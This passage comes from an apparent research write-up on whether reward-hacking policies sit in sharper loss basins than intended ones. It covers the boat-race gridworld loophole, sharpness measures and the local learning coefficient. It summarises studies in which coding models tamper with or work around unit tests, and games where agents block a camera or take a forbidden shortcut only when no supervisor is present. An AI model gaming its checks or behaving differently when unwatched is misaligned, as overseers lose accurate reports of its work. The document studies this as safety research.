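Lapping the track and stepping on and off one arrow tile both average half a point per step, as calculated earlier, and their rewards also match at every step. On the board that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prints for language-model agents, the boat starts in the top-left corner and the arrow tiles lie between the four blank corners. With 3 points for an arrow and a penalty of 1 per step, either policy earns +2 on its first step, −1 on its second, +2 on its third, and so on. Their returns are therefore equal for every episode length and every discount.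 No other policy can beat them, because no two arrow tiles are neighbors and the boat can enter one at most every second step. Over the 100 steps that Leike and colleagues allow, the maximum is 50 × 3 − 100 = 50. The tie agrees with the PyPI description of *Safety Gridworlds Gymnasium*, a later port of the games, that other solutions get the same reward as going around.

Çağatan and Zhao stop episodes after 50 steps, which lowers the maximum proxy return to 25, although they list it as about 50. The lapping model and the exploiting model both earn proxy returns close to 25.

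The exploit in the boat race also doesn't need precise actions. If a random move sometimes replaces the one the policy chose, the exploit and the intended policy lose the same amount of reward on average, provided that each has learned what to do on every tile. This is because the reward depends only on whether the boat is on an arrow or a corner and whether it leaves the corner clockwise. The argument that exploits need precision therefore doesn't apply to this game, and finding large basins for its exploits would not tell us much about exploits that depend on exact timing.

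The policies are easy to label by their true return, which is the number of net clockwise moves. If a boat always leaves a corner clockwise, and goes forward from an arrow tile with probability p and back otherwise, its expected true return over 100 steps is exactly 100p. An experimenter could label policies with an expected return above 90 as intended and those below 10 as exploits, and exclude the rest.

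Training on the published game does not reach both behaviors. A2C and Rainbow find the exploit by themselves when trained on the proxy, and Huang, Ostrow and colleagues noted in their null-space study that PPO does too. The reason is probably the order in which the agent learns the tiles. Every episode begins in the same corner, so the boat soon learns to enter the first arrow tile from there, say with probability 0.9. At the next corner it still picks one of four moves at random, so it enters the second arrow tile with probability 0.25. From the first arrow tile, the expected reward for the next entry is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points if the boat goes back and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 if it goes forward. Learning therefore pushes the boat backward long before it can discover that both routes earn the same number of points.

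This head start comes from where the episodes begin, not from the size of a basin. If episodes began on random tiles, the boat would learn all four corners at about the same pace, and going forward should look as good as going back. The share of episodes with a random start could then be the dial. No published study seems to have tried this, so it would need pilot runs. Many algorithms also give the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Among policies with equal return, this bonus favors p = 0.5, which gets no label, so the experimenter should phase out the bonus before training ends.

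Leike and colleagues attribute the loophole to the reward not being "potential shaped". Under potential-based shaping, every state has a value and the agent receives the difference when it moves from one state to another, so a round trip earns nothing (leaving discounting aside). If the value depended only on the tile, a full lap would also earn nothing. To close the loophole while still rewarding laps, the value has to depend on the total distance traveled around the track. In practice, this means subtracting 3 points when the boat leaves an arrow tile backward. Stepping on and off the tile then earns 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 points every two steps, while lapping still earns 0.5 points per step.

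Training in the closed version tests whether the network and the algorithm can learn to lap at all. If they can't, the loophole doesn't explain the absence of laps in the open version. Training in the closed version also produces extra lapping policies, which have zero proxy regret in the open game too. The experimenter should still measure them on the open game's surface, because turning back loses points in the closed game, which makes its surface steeper around the same weights.

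### A tie puts both behaviors on the same floor

The null-space study found that the exploit and intended policies share a basin in the boat race. The same is true in every game where the two policies tie exactly for the highest return and the agent can see the full state. Wherever two optimal policies choose different actions, both actions are optimal, so an agent can randomize between them without lowering its return. Requiring equal returns therefore tends to join the basins that the experimenter wants to compare, as long as the network can represent the mixtures.

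An experimenter who wants separate basins has to make mixing costly, and hiding information from the agent does this. Suppose an agent without memory picks up a red or a blue key and later has to choose between a red and a blue door, without being able to see which key it holds. Matching colors pay 1 point and mismatches pay nothing. The designers want red, so blue is the exploit. If the agent picks the blue key with probability p and the blue door with probability q, its expected return is

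pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The intended policy has p = q = 0 and the exploit has p = q = 1, and both earn the maximum return of 1. Any continuous path between them passes through p = 0.5, where the expected return is 0.5 whatever q is, so the two policies have separate basins for any regret threshold below 0.5. The same trick would work in a larger game, though it makes the game more artificial.

### Coding tasks and other tests of language models

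Most recent work on reward hacking uses language models that write programs. The model earns its reward when its program passes a set of tests, and an exploit passes by interfering with the tests or working around them. A second set of tests that the model can't access can supply the true reward.

The environment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) comes closest to meeting the requirements. Wu and Tang trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on LeetCode problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could change the tests, but nothing in the prompt suggested it. Both models went through the same stages in all five seeds. For about the first ten steps, they often tampered with the tests, mostly without success. They then turned to honest solutions. From about step 25, they found a form of tampering that worked, and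 it became their main strategy.

An honest solution and a successful exploit earn the same reward on any one problem. But these models could solve only some of the medium and hard problems, so the exploit earned more reward over the whole set. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, but the smaller model still returned to it.

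They then limited how many correct solutions could count toward the update at each training step. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to tampering sooner. The limit changes what the model learns from but not the reward for any answer, so the regret surface stays the same. Depending on the limit, the larger model can reach either behavior from the same starting weights and on the same problems.

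The honest and exploiting models came from different settings of the limit. A geometric test would be better with one setting at which some seeds produce honest models and others produce exploiting ones. The two groups also need matching returns. One way to get these is to compute proxy regret only on problems that honest models solve reliably, chosen using training runs that are then excluded from the comparison. Wu and Tang already trained both models without access to the tests, which provides the closed-loophole control.

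Seeds did split under one setting in another experiment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model with 70 billion weights on 103 coding problems, with five runs when the prompt hinted at the exploits. Some of these runs never learned to exploit, while the others ended up exploiting almost 100 percent of the time. However, Jose and Stastny had deliberately made the tests wrong, so a correct program failed them. A run that didn't exploit could not have earned the full reward by solving the problems, so its model is an unsuccessful policy rather than an intended one. Correcting the tests but keeping the loopholes might preserve the split and make the returns comparable. Jose and Stastny also trained on a version without the loopholes.

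In other testbeds, it was hard to get models to exploit at all. *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker supplies the true reward. A model could in principle work out the exploit from clues in the problem description. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights in many ways, and the models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew five times more slowly than the reward itself.

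Part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed. If an experimenter labeled policies by the gap alone, a policy that wrote buggy code without exploiting the checker would count as an exploiter. A label for coding tasks therefore has to depend on what the program does as well as on the gap.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of exploits and tested them on types of exploit not in the examples. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 (32 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion) each found about 35 percent of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the time, and Qwen less than 5 percent. Qwen could therefore use these exploits about as well as GPT-OSS, but did so less readily.

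The UK AI Security Institute made an open reproduction of an Anthropic experiment, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three loopholes. In one setting, they described the exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway at most of the KL penalty strengths tested. In the other setting, the researchers left the exploits out of the prompt but first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. With two seeds per model, both Olmo models learned to use the exploits, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

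In the second setting, no model exploited with one seed but not the other. Training on the documents also moves the starting weights, perhaps to the edge of an exploit's basin. If so, a high rate of exploits would reflect that shift rather than the basin's size. Honest solutions were probably rare, because Golechha and colleagues removed every problem that a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could solve in one try. They also trained comparison models with the loopholes disabled, which show what the same training does without exploits but don't show that an honest policy could have matched the exploit's reward.

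GPT-OSS was the model family that learned exploits more readily in EleutherAI's experiments, but here it was the one that failed to learn them. How often a model exploits evidently depends on its family, the problems and how it was prepared, so it would be rash to infer basin sizes from these rates.

In the text version of the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao gave their models no hints or preparation, only the grid, the agent's identity and the list of possible moves. Before training, their smaller models scored near the bottom. After training, models of every size from 1.5 to 14 billion weights stepped back and forth on one tile, although the researchers stopped the largest model's training before it finished. The models never sampled a policy of completing laps, so training could not reinforce one. This is the exploration problem again, and here the exploit and the intended behavior had equal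 returns, so a higher return can't explain why the models learned the exploit.

However, instructions can shift the behavior. Untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged a true return of −9.06 without a stated goal and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Varying the fraction of early training episodes that include this instruction might therefore control how often training reaches the intended behavior instead of the exploit, though nobody seems to have tried it.

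Small networks in grid games look like a better choice than coding models for a first test. The boat-race policies of Huang, Ostrow and colleagues have about 16,000 weights, so it takes little compute to train hundreds of them and closely study the parameter space around each one. Later tests could use coding models to see whether the result holds for exploits that people worry about.

### Separating exploits from simple policies

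Another problem with the boat race is that the exploit is simpler than the intended behavior. When every episode starts in the same corner, the exploit requires the right move on two tiles, while lapping requires it on all eight. If the exploit had the lower λ, its simplicity could fully explain the difference.

If the designers had wanted the boat to guard its starting corner, stepping on and off the first arrow tile would be the intended behavior and lapping would be the exploit. The proxy reward and every basin would be the same, so being an exploit can't by itself make a basin smaller. If exploits do tend to have smaller basins, it must be because the flaws people leave in rewards tend to favor a certain kind of policy, such as one that is complex or needs precision.

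An experiment can separate these possibilities by pairing the boat race with a game in which the exploit is the more complex behavior. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces results from such a game. On a four-by-four board, the agent should put one object into its proper place in view of a camera. It can instead move a box in front of the camera and then score twice. Ordinary training produced the exploit at a rate of 91.5 percent and the intended behavior at 7.7 percent, so it can reach both. These rates don't show whether different runs settled on different behaviors or single policies mixed them.

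The exploit pays more in the published game, but a small change produces a tie. Let an object placed in view of the camera earn 2 points and a hidden one earn 1, and cap the total at 2. Without a cost per step or a discount, both behaviors then earn 2 points. The four cells of the design are:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Boat race: step on and off one arrow tile | Camera game: block the camera, then place two objects |
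| Intended | Camera game: place one object in view | Boat race: lap the track |

The experimenter has to define simplicity without using λ, since λ is one of the outcomes. A reasonable measure is the number of different situations in which a wrong move would lower the policy's proxy return. In the boat race, the exploit has two such situations and the laps have eight.

Let e be the amount that being an exploit adds to λ, and c the amount that being complex adds. Subtracting the intended policy's λ from the exploit's within each game gives

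boat race: e − c  
camera game: e + c

The average of the two differences is e, and half the gap between them is c. If the exploit's λ were 90 lower than the intended behavior's in the boat race and 110 higher in the camera game, then e would be 10 and c would be 100, and complexity would account for most of both differences. An experimenter who ran only the camera game would conclude that exploits have much smaller basins.

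This calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that the difference in complexity matters equally in both games. These are strong assumptions for two such different boards. The boat race with random starts provides a check that needs neither. Both policies must then specify a move for all eight tiles. They make the same moves from the corners and opposite moves from the arrow tiles, so the difference in λ between them estimates e directly. The match isn't perfect, because lapping is slightly more regular. It makes the same move from each arrow tile as from the corner before it.

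Two or three games also contain only two or three flaws, and the change of labels above shows why that is too few for a claim about exploits in general. Several published games could widen the sample once their payoffs are adjusted:

- In the tomato game of Leike and colleagues, the agent should keep plants watered, but it can step into a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The exploit is simple, and it pays more than honest watering can, because each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. Paying less for time in the bucket would bring the two level.
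- In the rocks-and-diamonds game that PyPI describes, the agent should push only diamonds to a goal area. It can first flip a switch so that rocks earn points too. This exploit is complex, and a lower price for rocks would reduce its advantage.
- In the absent-supervisor game, also by Leike and colleagues, the agent should always take the long way to the goal. The exploit is to take a forbidden shortcut only when no supervisor is present, so it depends on a signal that the intended policy can ignore. Making the shortcut as long as the permitted route would give both policies the same return.

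## Which sharpness measures survive a rescaling of the weights?

After training exploit and intended policies to equal returns, the experimenter has to choose a measure of sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed how to rescale a network's weights so that the most common measures rise as high as one likes while the network computes exactly the same function. Exploit policies could therefore measure as sharper for reasons unrelated to their behavior.

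### One function, many values of sharpness

The objection relies on a property of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU unit by a positive factor α also multiplies its output by α. Dividing the outgoing weights by α then leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

Two weights, a and b, are enough to see the effect. Let the loss be (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. At those points, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has the diagonal entries 2b² and 2a², and its trace is their sum:

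at (1, 1): 2 + 2 = 4  
at (10, 0.1): 0.02 + 200 ≈ 200

Both settings compute the same product, but the second looks 50 times sharper. Using the largest eigenvalue instead doesn't help, because only one direction curves at these points, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace. Random perturbations of a fixed length, like the 32 that Ackermann and colleagues tried, have the same problem, because the average rise in loss is proportional to the trace for small steps.

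The basin's volume is also useless as a measure of sharpness. The strip of low loss around the curve ab = 1 gets thinner as a grows, but it never ends, and its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for every nonzero minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A finite volume requires a measure that discounts very large weights, such as the distribution of initial weights.

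Training is unlikely to end at (10, 0.1), but the measured sharpness still depends partly on where the run started. With small steps, gradient descent on this loss keeps a² − b² constant, so a run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1) with a trace of 4, while a run from (1.5, 0.5) ends near (1.55, 0.64) with a trace of 5.7. Policies trained with identical settings shouldn't differ systematically in this way, but unequal training lengths or learning rates could produce a systematic difference, and the one the experiment is looking for may be small.

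### Measuring relative changes

The remedy in the example is to multiply each curvature by the square of its weight. This gives a²·2b² + b²·2a² = 4(ab)², which is 4 at both points. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, developed this idea into adaptive sharpness. Written for proxy regret, the worst-case version is

S_max = max G(w + ε) − G(w), over all ε with ‖ε/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is weight by weight. The average-case version, in the form used by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, applies random noise:

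S_avg = the average of G(w₁(1 + ρz₁), …, wₙ(1 + ρzₙ)) − G(w),

where each z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Each weight moves by a percentage of its size instead of a fixed amount. In the example, the perturbed product is ab(1 + ρz₁)(1 + ρz₂), so only the product ab matters, and the invariance holds at every ρ. For small ρ, S_avg is about (ρ²/2) × the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i. At a minimum, this is the ordinary curvature with the logarithms of the weights as coordinates, in which a rescaling is only a shift.

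Adaptive sharpness is invariant to any multiplication of individual weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. This includes rescaling a ReLU unit, rescaling a whole layer, and changing the size of weights whose scale a normalization layer removes. But there are several changes it doesn't cover:

- Implementations usually replace |w| with |w| + η to avoid dividing by zero, and Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, give 0.01 as the typical η. In the example, the weighted trace is then 4.1 at (1, 1), 4.4 at (10, 0.1) and 10.0 at (100, 0.01).
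- A policy that chooses among actions by softmax turns a score for each action into a probability, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Output biases of (0, 1) and (10, 11) therefore give the same policy. But changing each bias by up to 1 percent can alter the gap between the scores by 0.01 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.
- Kwon and colleagues suggest fixing the size of bias perturbations to solve this second problem. That breaks the invariance to rescaling, because a unit's bias has to grow with its incoming weights.
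- Dividing by the norm of a whole layer, instead of by each weight, gives a measure that survives rescaling the layer but not rescaling one unit in it.

Adaptive sharpness also never perturbs a weight that is exactly zero, so it doesn't measure the loss's curvature along that weight. A policy with many zero weights may look flat for that reason.

### Measures of a single layer

Relative flatness, proposed in 2021, usually applies to the last layer. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, define it as

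κ = the sum over s and s′ of ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ × Trace(H_s,s′),

where w_s is the list of weights leading to the layer's output s, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, and H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives with respect to w_s and w_s′. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

κ stays the same if the whole layer grows by a factor of α while its inputs shrink by the same factor, or if one of the layer's outputs grows and later weights compensate. But it changes if the rescaling affects only one input. Suppose a network computes w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ from two features, with squared error as its loss and all four numbers equal to 1. Then κ = 2 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 8. Changing w₁ to 10 and φ₁ to 0.1, which the last hidden layer of a ReLU policy permits, leaves the output unchanged but raises κ to 2 × 101 × 1.01, or about 204.

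Rényi sharpness, from Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measures how uneven a layer's curvatures are. It divides each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by their sum, treats the results as probabilities, and takes the negative of their Rényi entropy:

−(1/(1 − q)) × log Σ (λᵢ/Σλⱼ)^q,

where the λs here are eigenvalues and the experimenter chooses q. It's invariant to rescaling whole layers, but in general not to rescaling separate units. It also fails to capture what the hypothesis is about. If one policy's curvatures are all 100 times another's, its basin is about ten times narrower in every curved direction, yet both policies have the same Rényi sharpness.

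### The symmetries of attention

Transformers allow a wider range of weight changes that leave the output the same. An attention layer compares pieces of text through the product GHᵀ of two weight matrices, and replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Ordinary rescaling is the special case in which A is diagonal. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate in *Hide & Seek* that such symmetries make half the weights of a typical self-attention layer redundant.

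Adaptive sharpness can change when the weights are rotated, even if the network still computes the same function. Let the loss be (g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ − 1)², and measure adaptive sharpness by weighting each curvature by its squared weight and adding the results. At g = h = (1, 0), the sum is 4. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives g = h = (0.71, 0.71), which computes the same thing, but the sum drops to 2. The ordinary trace is 4 at both points, though rescaling the weights can change it while leaving adaptive sharpness the same.

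Da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent settings of the weights as one point in a smaller space, called the quotient. Their geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a given distance in that space. This requires a measure of length that agrees at equivalent settings. One that works for attention gives a change (ξ, ζ) of G and H the squared length

Trace((GᵀG)⁻¹ξᵀξ) + Trace((HᵀH)⁻¹ζᵀζ).

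If G and H are single numbers, this is the squared relative change, as in adaptive sharpness. Perturbations follow geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space. For attention, the paper approximates these geodesics to second order. Other measures of length would also be unchanged by the symmetry, so an experimenter has to choose one in advance.

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that flatness is an intrinsic property only after the symmetry directions are removed. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) bounds the trace of the Hessian on the quotient, the space that remains after this removal. If SGD is stable at a solution, meaning that a step doesn't enlarge small deviations on average, the trace is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. The proof assumes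 squared error and a perfect fit to the training data, so the bound doesn't carry over to a policy's return. It does show that training settings can limit sharpness regardless of what the network has learned.

The table applies to ReLU networks and to measures computed on the weights that change.

| Measure | Rescale a whole layer | Rescale one unit | Mix attention weights by an invertible matrix | Multiply the reward |
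|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue | Changes | Changes | Changes, except under rotation | Changes |
| Adaptive sharpness, with η = 0 | Same | Same | Changes, unless the matrix only rescales or reorders | Changes |
| Relative flatness | Same | Same for the layer's outputs, not its inputs | Not designed for this | Changes |
| Rényi sharpness | Same | Changes | Changes, except under rotation | Same |
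| Geodesic sharpness | Same, if the quotient includes it | Same, if the quotient includes it | Same | Changes |

None of these measures keeps its value under every change of coordinates. Dinh and colleagues point out that describing the same networks with different parameters can make any minimum flatter or sharper than another. The LLC does keep its value under smooth, reversible changes, which is one reason to estimate it as well.

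### Does invariance make sharpness informative?

Researchers have mostly judged these measures by whether flatter networks do better on new data. They usually use Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Below, a positive τ means flatter networks generalize better.

Early evidence favored measures that are invariant to rescaling, such as adaptive sharpness. Kwon and colleagues found that the generalization gap (the difference between performance on training data and on new data) had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.17 with ordinary sharpness and 0.64 with adaptive sharpness. But when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks, the relationship mostly disappeared. Among 56 vision transformers with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative.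 Among 50 language models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45 to 95 percent.

The group also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on small images, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1 percent. For the convolutional networks, sharpness predicted test error well within groups that shared the same data augmentation, but not across groups. Sharpness also tended to fall as the learning rate rose, whether or not a higher learning rate helped. Using a higher learning rate for the intended policies could therefore be enough to make them flatter.

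Geodesic sharpness recovered stronger correlations, but their sign depended on the task. Da Silva and colleagues report these values of τ for the generalization gap, using two measures of length:

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 language models | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

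Removing the symmetries seems to have made the measurement less noisy. But the sharpest image classifiers generalized best, while among the language models the flattest did, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Other recent results are similarly mixed. Zhang and colleagues report a strong and consistent link for Rényi sharpness. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that classical sharpness is unreliable for the language model GPT-2, and that its correlation with the loss gap is strongly negative under AdamW, a common optimizer. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without standard regularization, using matched seeds. The regularized networks often did better on new data and were also sharper, including on relative flatness. In simpler tasks, they tightened the boundary between two classes, and the networks became sharper while still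 classifying everything correctly. They conclude that sharpness follows the complexity of the learned function. If that applies to policies, a complex intended policy could be sharper than a simple exploit, which is another reason to pair the boat race with the camera game.

Theory gives no general reason to expect flat solutions to be good either. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks, flatness provably implies generalization in some cases, but in others some of the flattest networks fail to generalize.

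Two invariant measures can rank the same solutions in opposite orders. For a simple linear model, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with one choice of scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. A solution with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 2 and a maximum of 2, while one with (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has a sum of 2.4 and a maximum of 0.6. The first is therefore flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. Which measure predicts generalization depends on whether the true answer has few or many nonzero coefficients.

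Invariance is necessary but not sufficient, since a measure that assigned the same value to every network would also be invariant. The reward-hacking test measures only the shape of the regret surface, so it doesn't need sharpness to predict generalization. However, the supervised results weaken the argument that exploits should be sharp because they are bad solutions.

### Reward scale and confident policies

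A policy's sharpness also depends on the scale of the rewards, a complication that a fixed training loss doesn't have. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policies unchanged but multiplies regret by 10, and with it the curvature and both versions of adaptive sharpness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) gives a formula for the Hessian of a policy's expected cost in which the cost multiplies every term, so the curvature scales with the cost.

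Within one game, the factor affects exploit and intended policies equally. It matters when an experimenter compares games, such as a boat race with a maximum return of 50 and a camera game with a maximum of 2. It also matters if the training code rescales rewards by a running estimate of their spread, because each seed then has a different scale. The solution is to measure every policy on the original rewards and divide its proxy regret by a fixed quantity for each game:

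G_norm(w) = (R_max − R(w)) / (R_max − R_random),

where R_random is the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The best policy then scores 0 and the random one scores 1.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measure flatness by the trace of the policy's Fisher information, which describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the weights. The trace doesn't include the reward, so it doesn't measure the loss of return. In the boat race, it would count a shift from lapping to stepping back and forth as sensitivity, even though that shift loses no return. Rescaling the weights also changes the trace.

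The size of a policy's action scores also affects its measured sharpness. Suppose a policy picks the right action with probability σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, and its regret is 1 − σ(z). Raising z from 5 to 10 only increases the probability from 99.3 to 99.995 percent, but the curvature times z² falls from 0.164 to 0.0045. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the same problem for classifiers and solve it by dividing the scores by their spread. Doing this to a policy would change its action probabilities and hence its return, so it's better to compare policies that are about equally random in their choices.

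### Both policies need the same free parameters

Sharpness also depends on which weights the experimenter perturbs. Language models are often trained with low-rank adapters. This method freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction BA, so the full matrix is W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with an adapter of rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. If the experimenter perturbs only B and A, a policy could look flat even though it is very sharp in directions that the adapter can't reach.

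Sharpness measured in an adapter's parameters differs from sharpness measured in the full weights, even in the directions they share. Take a single weight w = w₀ + ba, with a curvature of 2 in w. At a minimum of the loss, the trace with respect to a and b is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 if a = b = 1 and 0.04 if a = b = 0.1. A policy with a smaller correction therefore looks flatter, even though its curvature in w is the same. Da Silva and colleagues note that adapters also have the same symmetry as attention, so adaptive sharpness doesn't fully solve the problem.

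If one policy came from adapter training and the other from full training, the experimenter should add the adapter product BA to the base weights W₀ in the first and perturb the full weights of both. If both used adapters of the same shape, sharpness in the adapter weights is also worth reporting, but it covers only the surface that training could explore.

Sharpness-aware minimization can work better when it perturbs only a small fraction of the weights. Müller and colleagues applied it only to the parameters of normalization layers, typically 0.1 percent of the total. On one image benchmark, a large convolutional network reached 84.2 percent accuracy this way, compared with 83.1 percent when they perturbed all the weights and 80.7 percent with ordinary training. The restricted version reduced sharpness less than the full version did, which is another reason to doubt that flatness alone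 explains the benefit.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a value function, which predicts future reward but doesn't choose actions. Weights used only for that prediction don't affect return, so the experimenter should leave them out of the perturbation. Otherwise, part of a random perturbation's fixed length goes to weights that have no effect.

### What to report, and how to check it

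A sensible minimum for small ReLU policies is:

- **Average-case adaptive sharpness** of G_norm, with η = 0, as the main measure. Its first-order term cancels, so it still reflects curvature if training stopped slightly short of a maximum.
- **Worst-case adaptive sharpness**, found by gradient ascent, as a second measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues found about 20 steps typically sufficient for their networks. Away from a minimum, the slope dominates this measure at small radii, so the size of the gradient belongs beside it.
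- **The ordinary Hessian trace**, only for comparison with earlier studies.

For transformers, geodesic sharpness should replace adaptive sharpness in the attention layers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests that combining sharpness with the size of the weights makes a measure more robust to rescaling, because reducing one often increases the other. This fails in the two-weight example, where both quantities grow 50-fold from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

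Reasonable starting values for the radius ρ are 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which correspond to typical changes of 0.1 to 10 percent in each weight. Andriushchenko and colleagues used worst-case radii of 0.002 and 0.0005 in their main tests of large networks, but small policies may tolerate larger ones. Pilot runs can settle the range. At the smallest radii, doubling ρ should roughly quadruple the average-case measure, and the largest radius should push regret past the threshold that defines the basin. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a summary that depends less on any single radius. It's better to report the whole curve of sharpness against ρ, because a summary could hide a reversal in which exploits are sharper at small radii and flatter at large ones. The experimenter should still choose one radius in advance as the decisive test.

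Before comparing any policies, the experimenter should run a rescaling check on each measure:

1. Subtract the average across actions from the final layer's weights and biases. This removes the freedom to add the same number to every action's score.
2. Draw a random factor between 0.1 and 10 for each hidden unit. Multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by it, and divide the outgoing weights by it.
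3. Confirm that the action probabilities are the same in every state, up to rounding error.
4. Measure sharpness before and after, using the same random draws z.

Average-case adaptive sharpness should then be the same before and after the rescaling, up to rounding error, because each perturbed network computes the same function as its counterpart. In a small game like the boat race, the experimenter can calculate expected returns exactly, so sampling noise can't hide a failure. For attention layers and adapters, step 2 should use random invertible matrices instead. The check should use ReLU policies because networks with tanh units, which are common in reinforcement learning, allow only sign changes in step 2, and almost any measure would pass that test.

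## How is the local learning coefficient estimated for a policy, and when can the estimate be trusted?

Unlike the sharpness measures, the local learning coefficient λ stays the same under every smooth, reversible change of coordinates. But nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic policy, and the usual estimate depends on the scale of the weights, the settings of a random sampler and how confident the policy is in its actions.

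### An exponent instead of a curvature

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a solution w* whose regret is within ε of the regret at w*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the full version of the rule that this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears, and halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ. If one policy's λ is 10 higher than another's, each halving of ε shrinks its region by an additional factor of about 1,000.

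Two surfaces with two weights show what the exponent measures. If G = a² + b², where λ is 1, the region of low regret is a disc with area πε. If G = a²b², the region around the origin is a star with four arms along the axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1, its area is

4√ε · (1 − ½ log ε),

which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the star about 0.22.

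The Hessian can't distinguish the star from a level surface, where λ is 0, because every second derivative of a²b² is also zero at the origin. Such points occur in very simple networks. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should learn to output zero, has a squared error proportional to a²b².

A smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Near w*, it multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, so the new volume lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). This can change c but not the exponent. The argument holds only in the limit of small ε, because the volume at any fixed ε does change. Likewise, multiplying every reward by 10 replaces V(ε) with V(ε/10), which does not change λ. In the earlier example of (ab − 1)², λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the Hessian trace differs by a factor of 50.

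The map has to be reversible, however. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight,

f = w⁸ · f₁ + (1 − w⁸) · f₂,

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 where the model computes f₁ and only 1/16 where it computes f₂, because w⁸ hardly moves near zero. Writing v for w⁸ would raise the second value to 1/2, but that substitution isn't smoothly reversible at zero. λ therefore measures how complex a function is for one particular network. A comparison between exploit and intended policies makes sense only if both use the same architecture.

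### Estimating λ by shaking the weights

Nobody can measure volumes directly on a grid in thousands of dimensions. The estimator instead draws random weights near w* and records how much worse the resulting policies are. It draws them from the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · G_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

and computes

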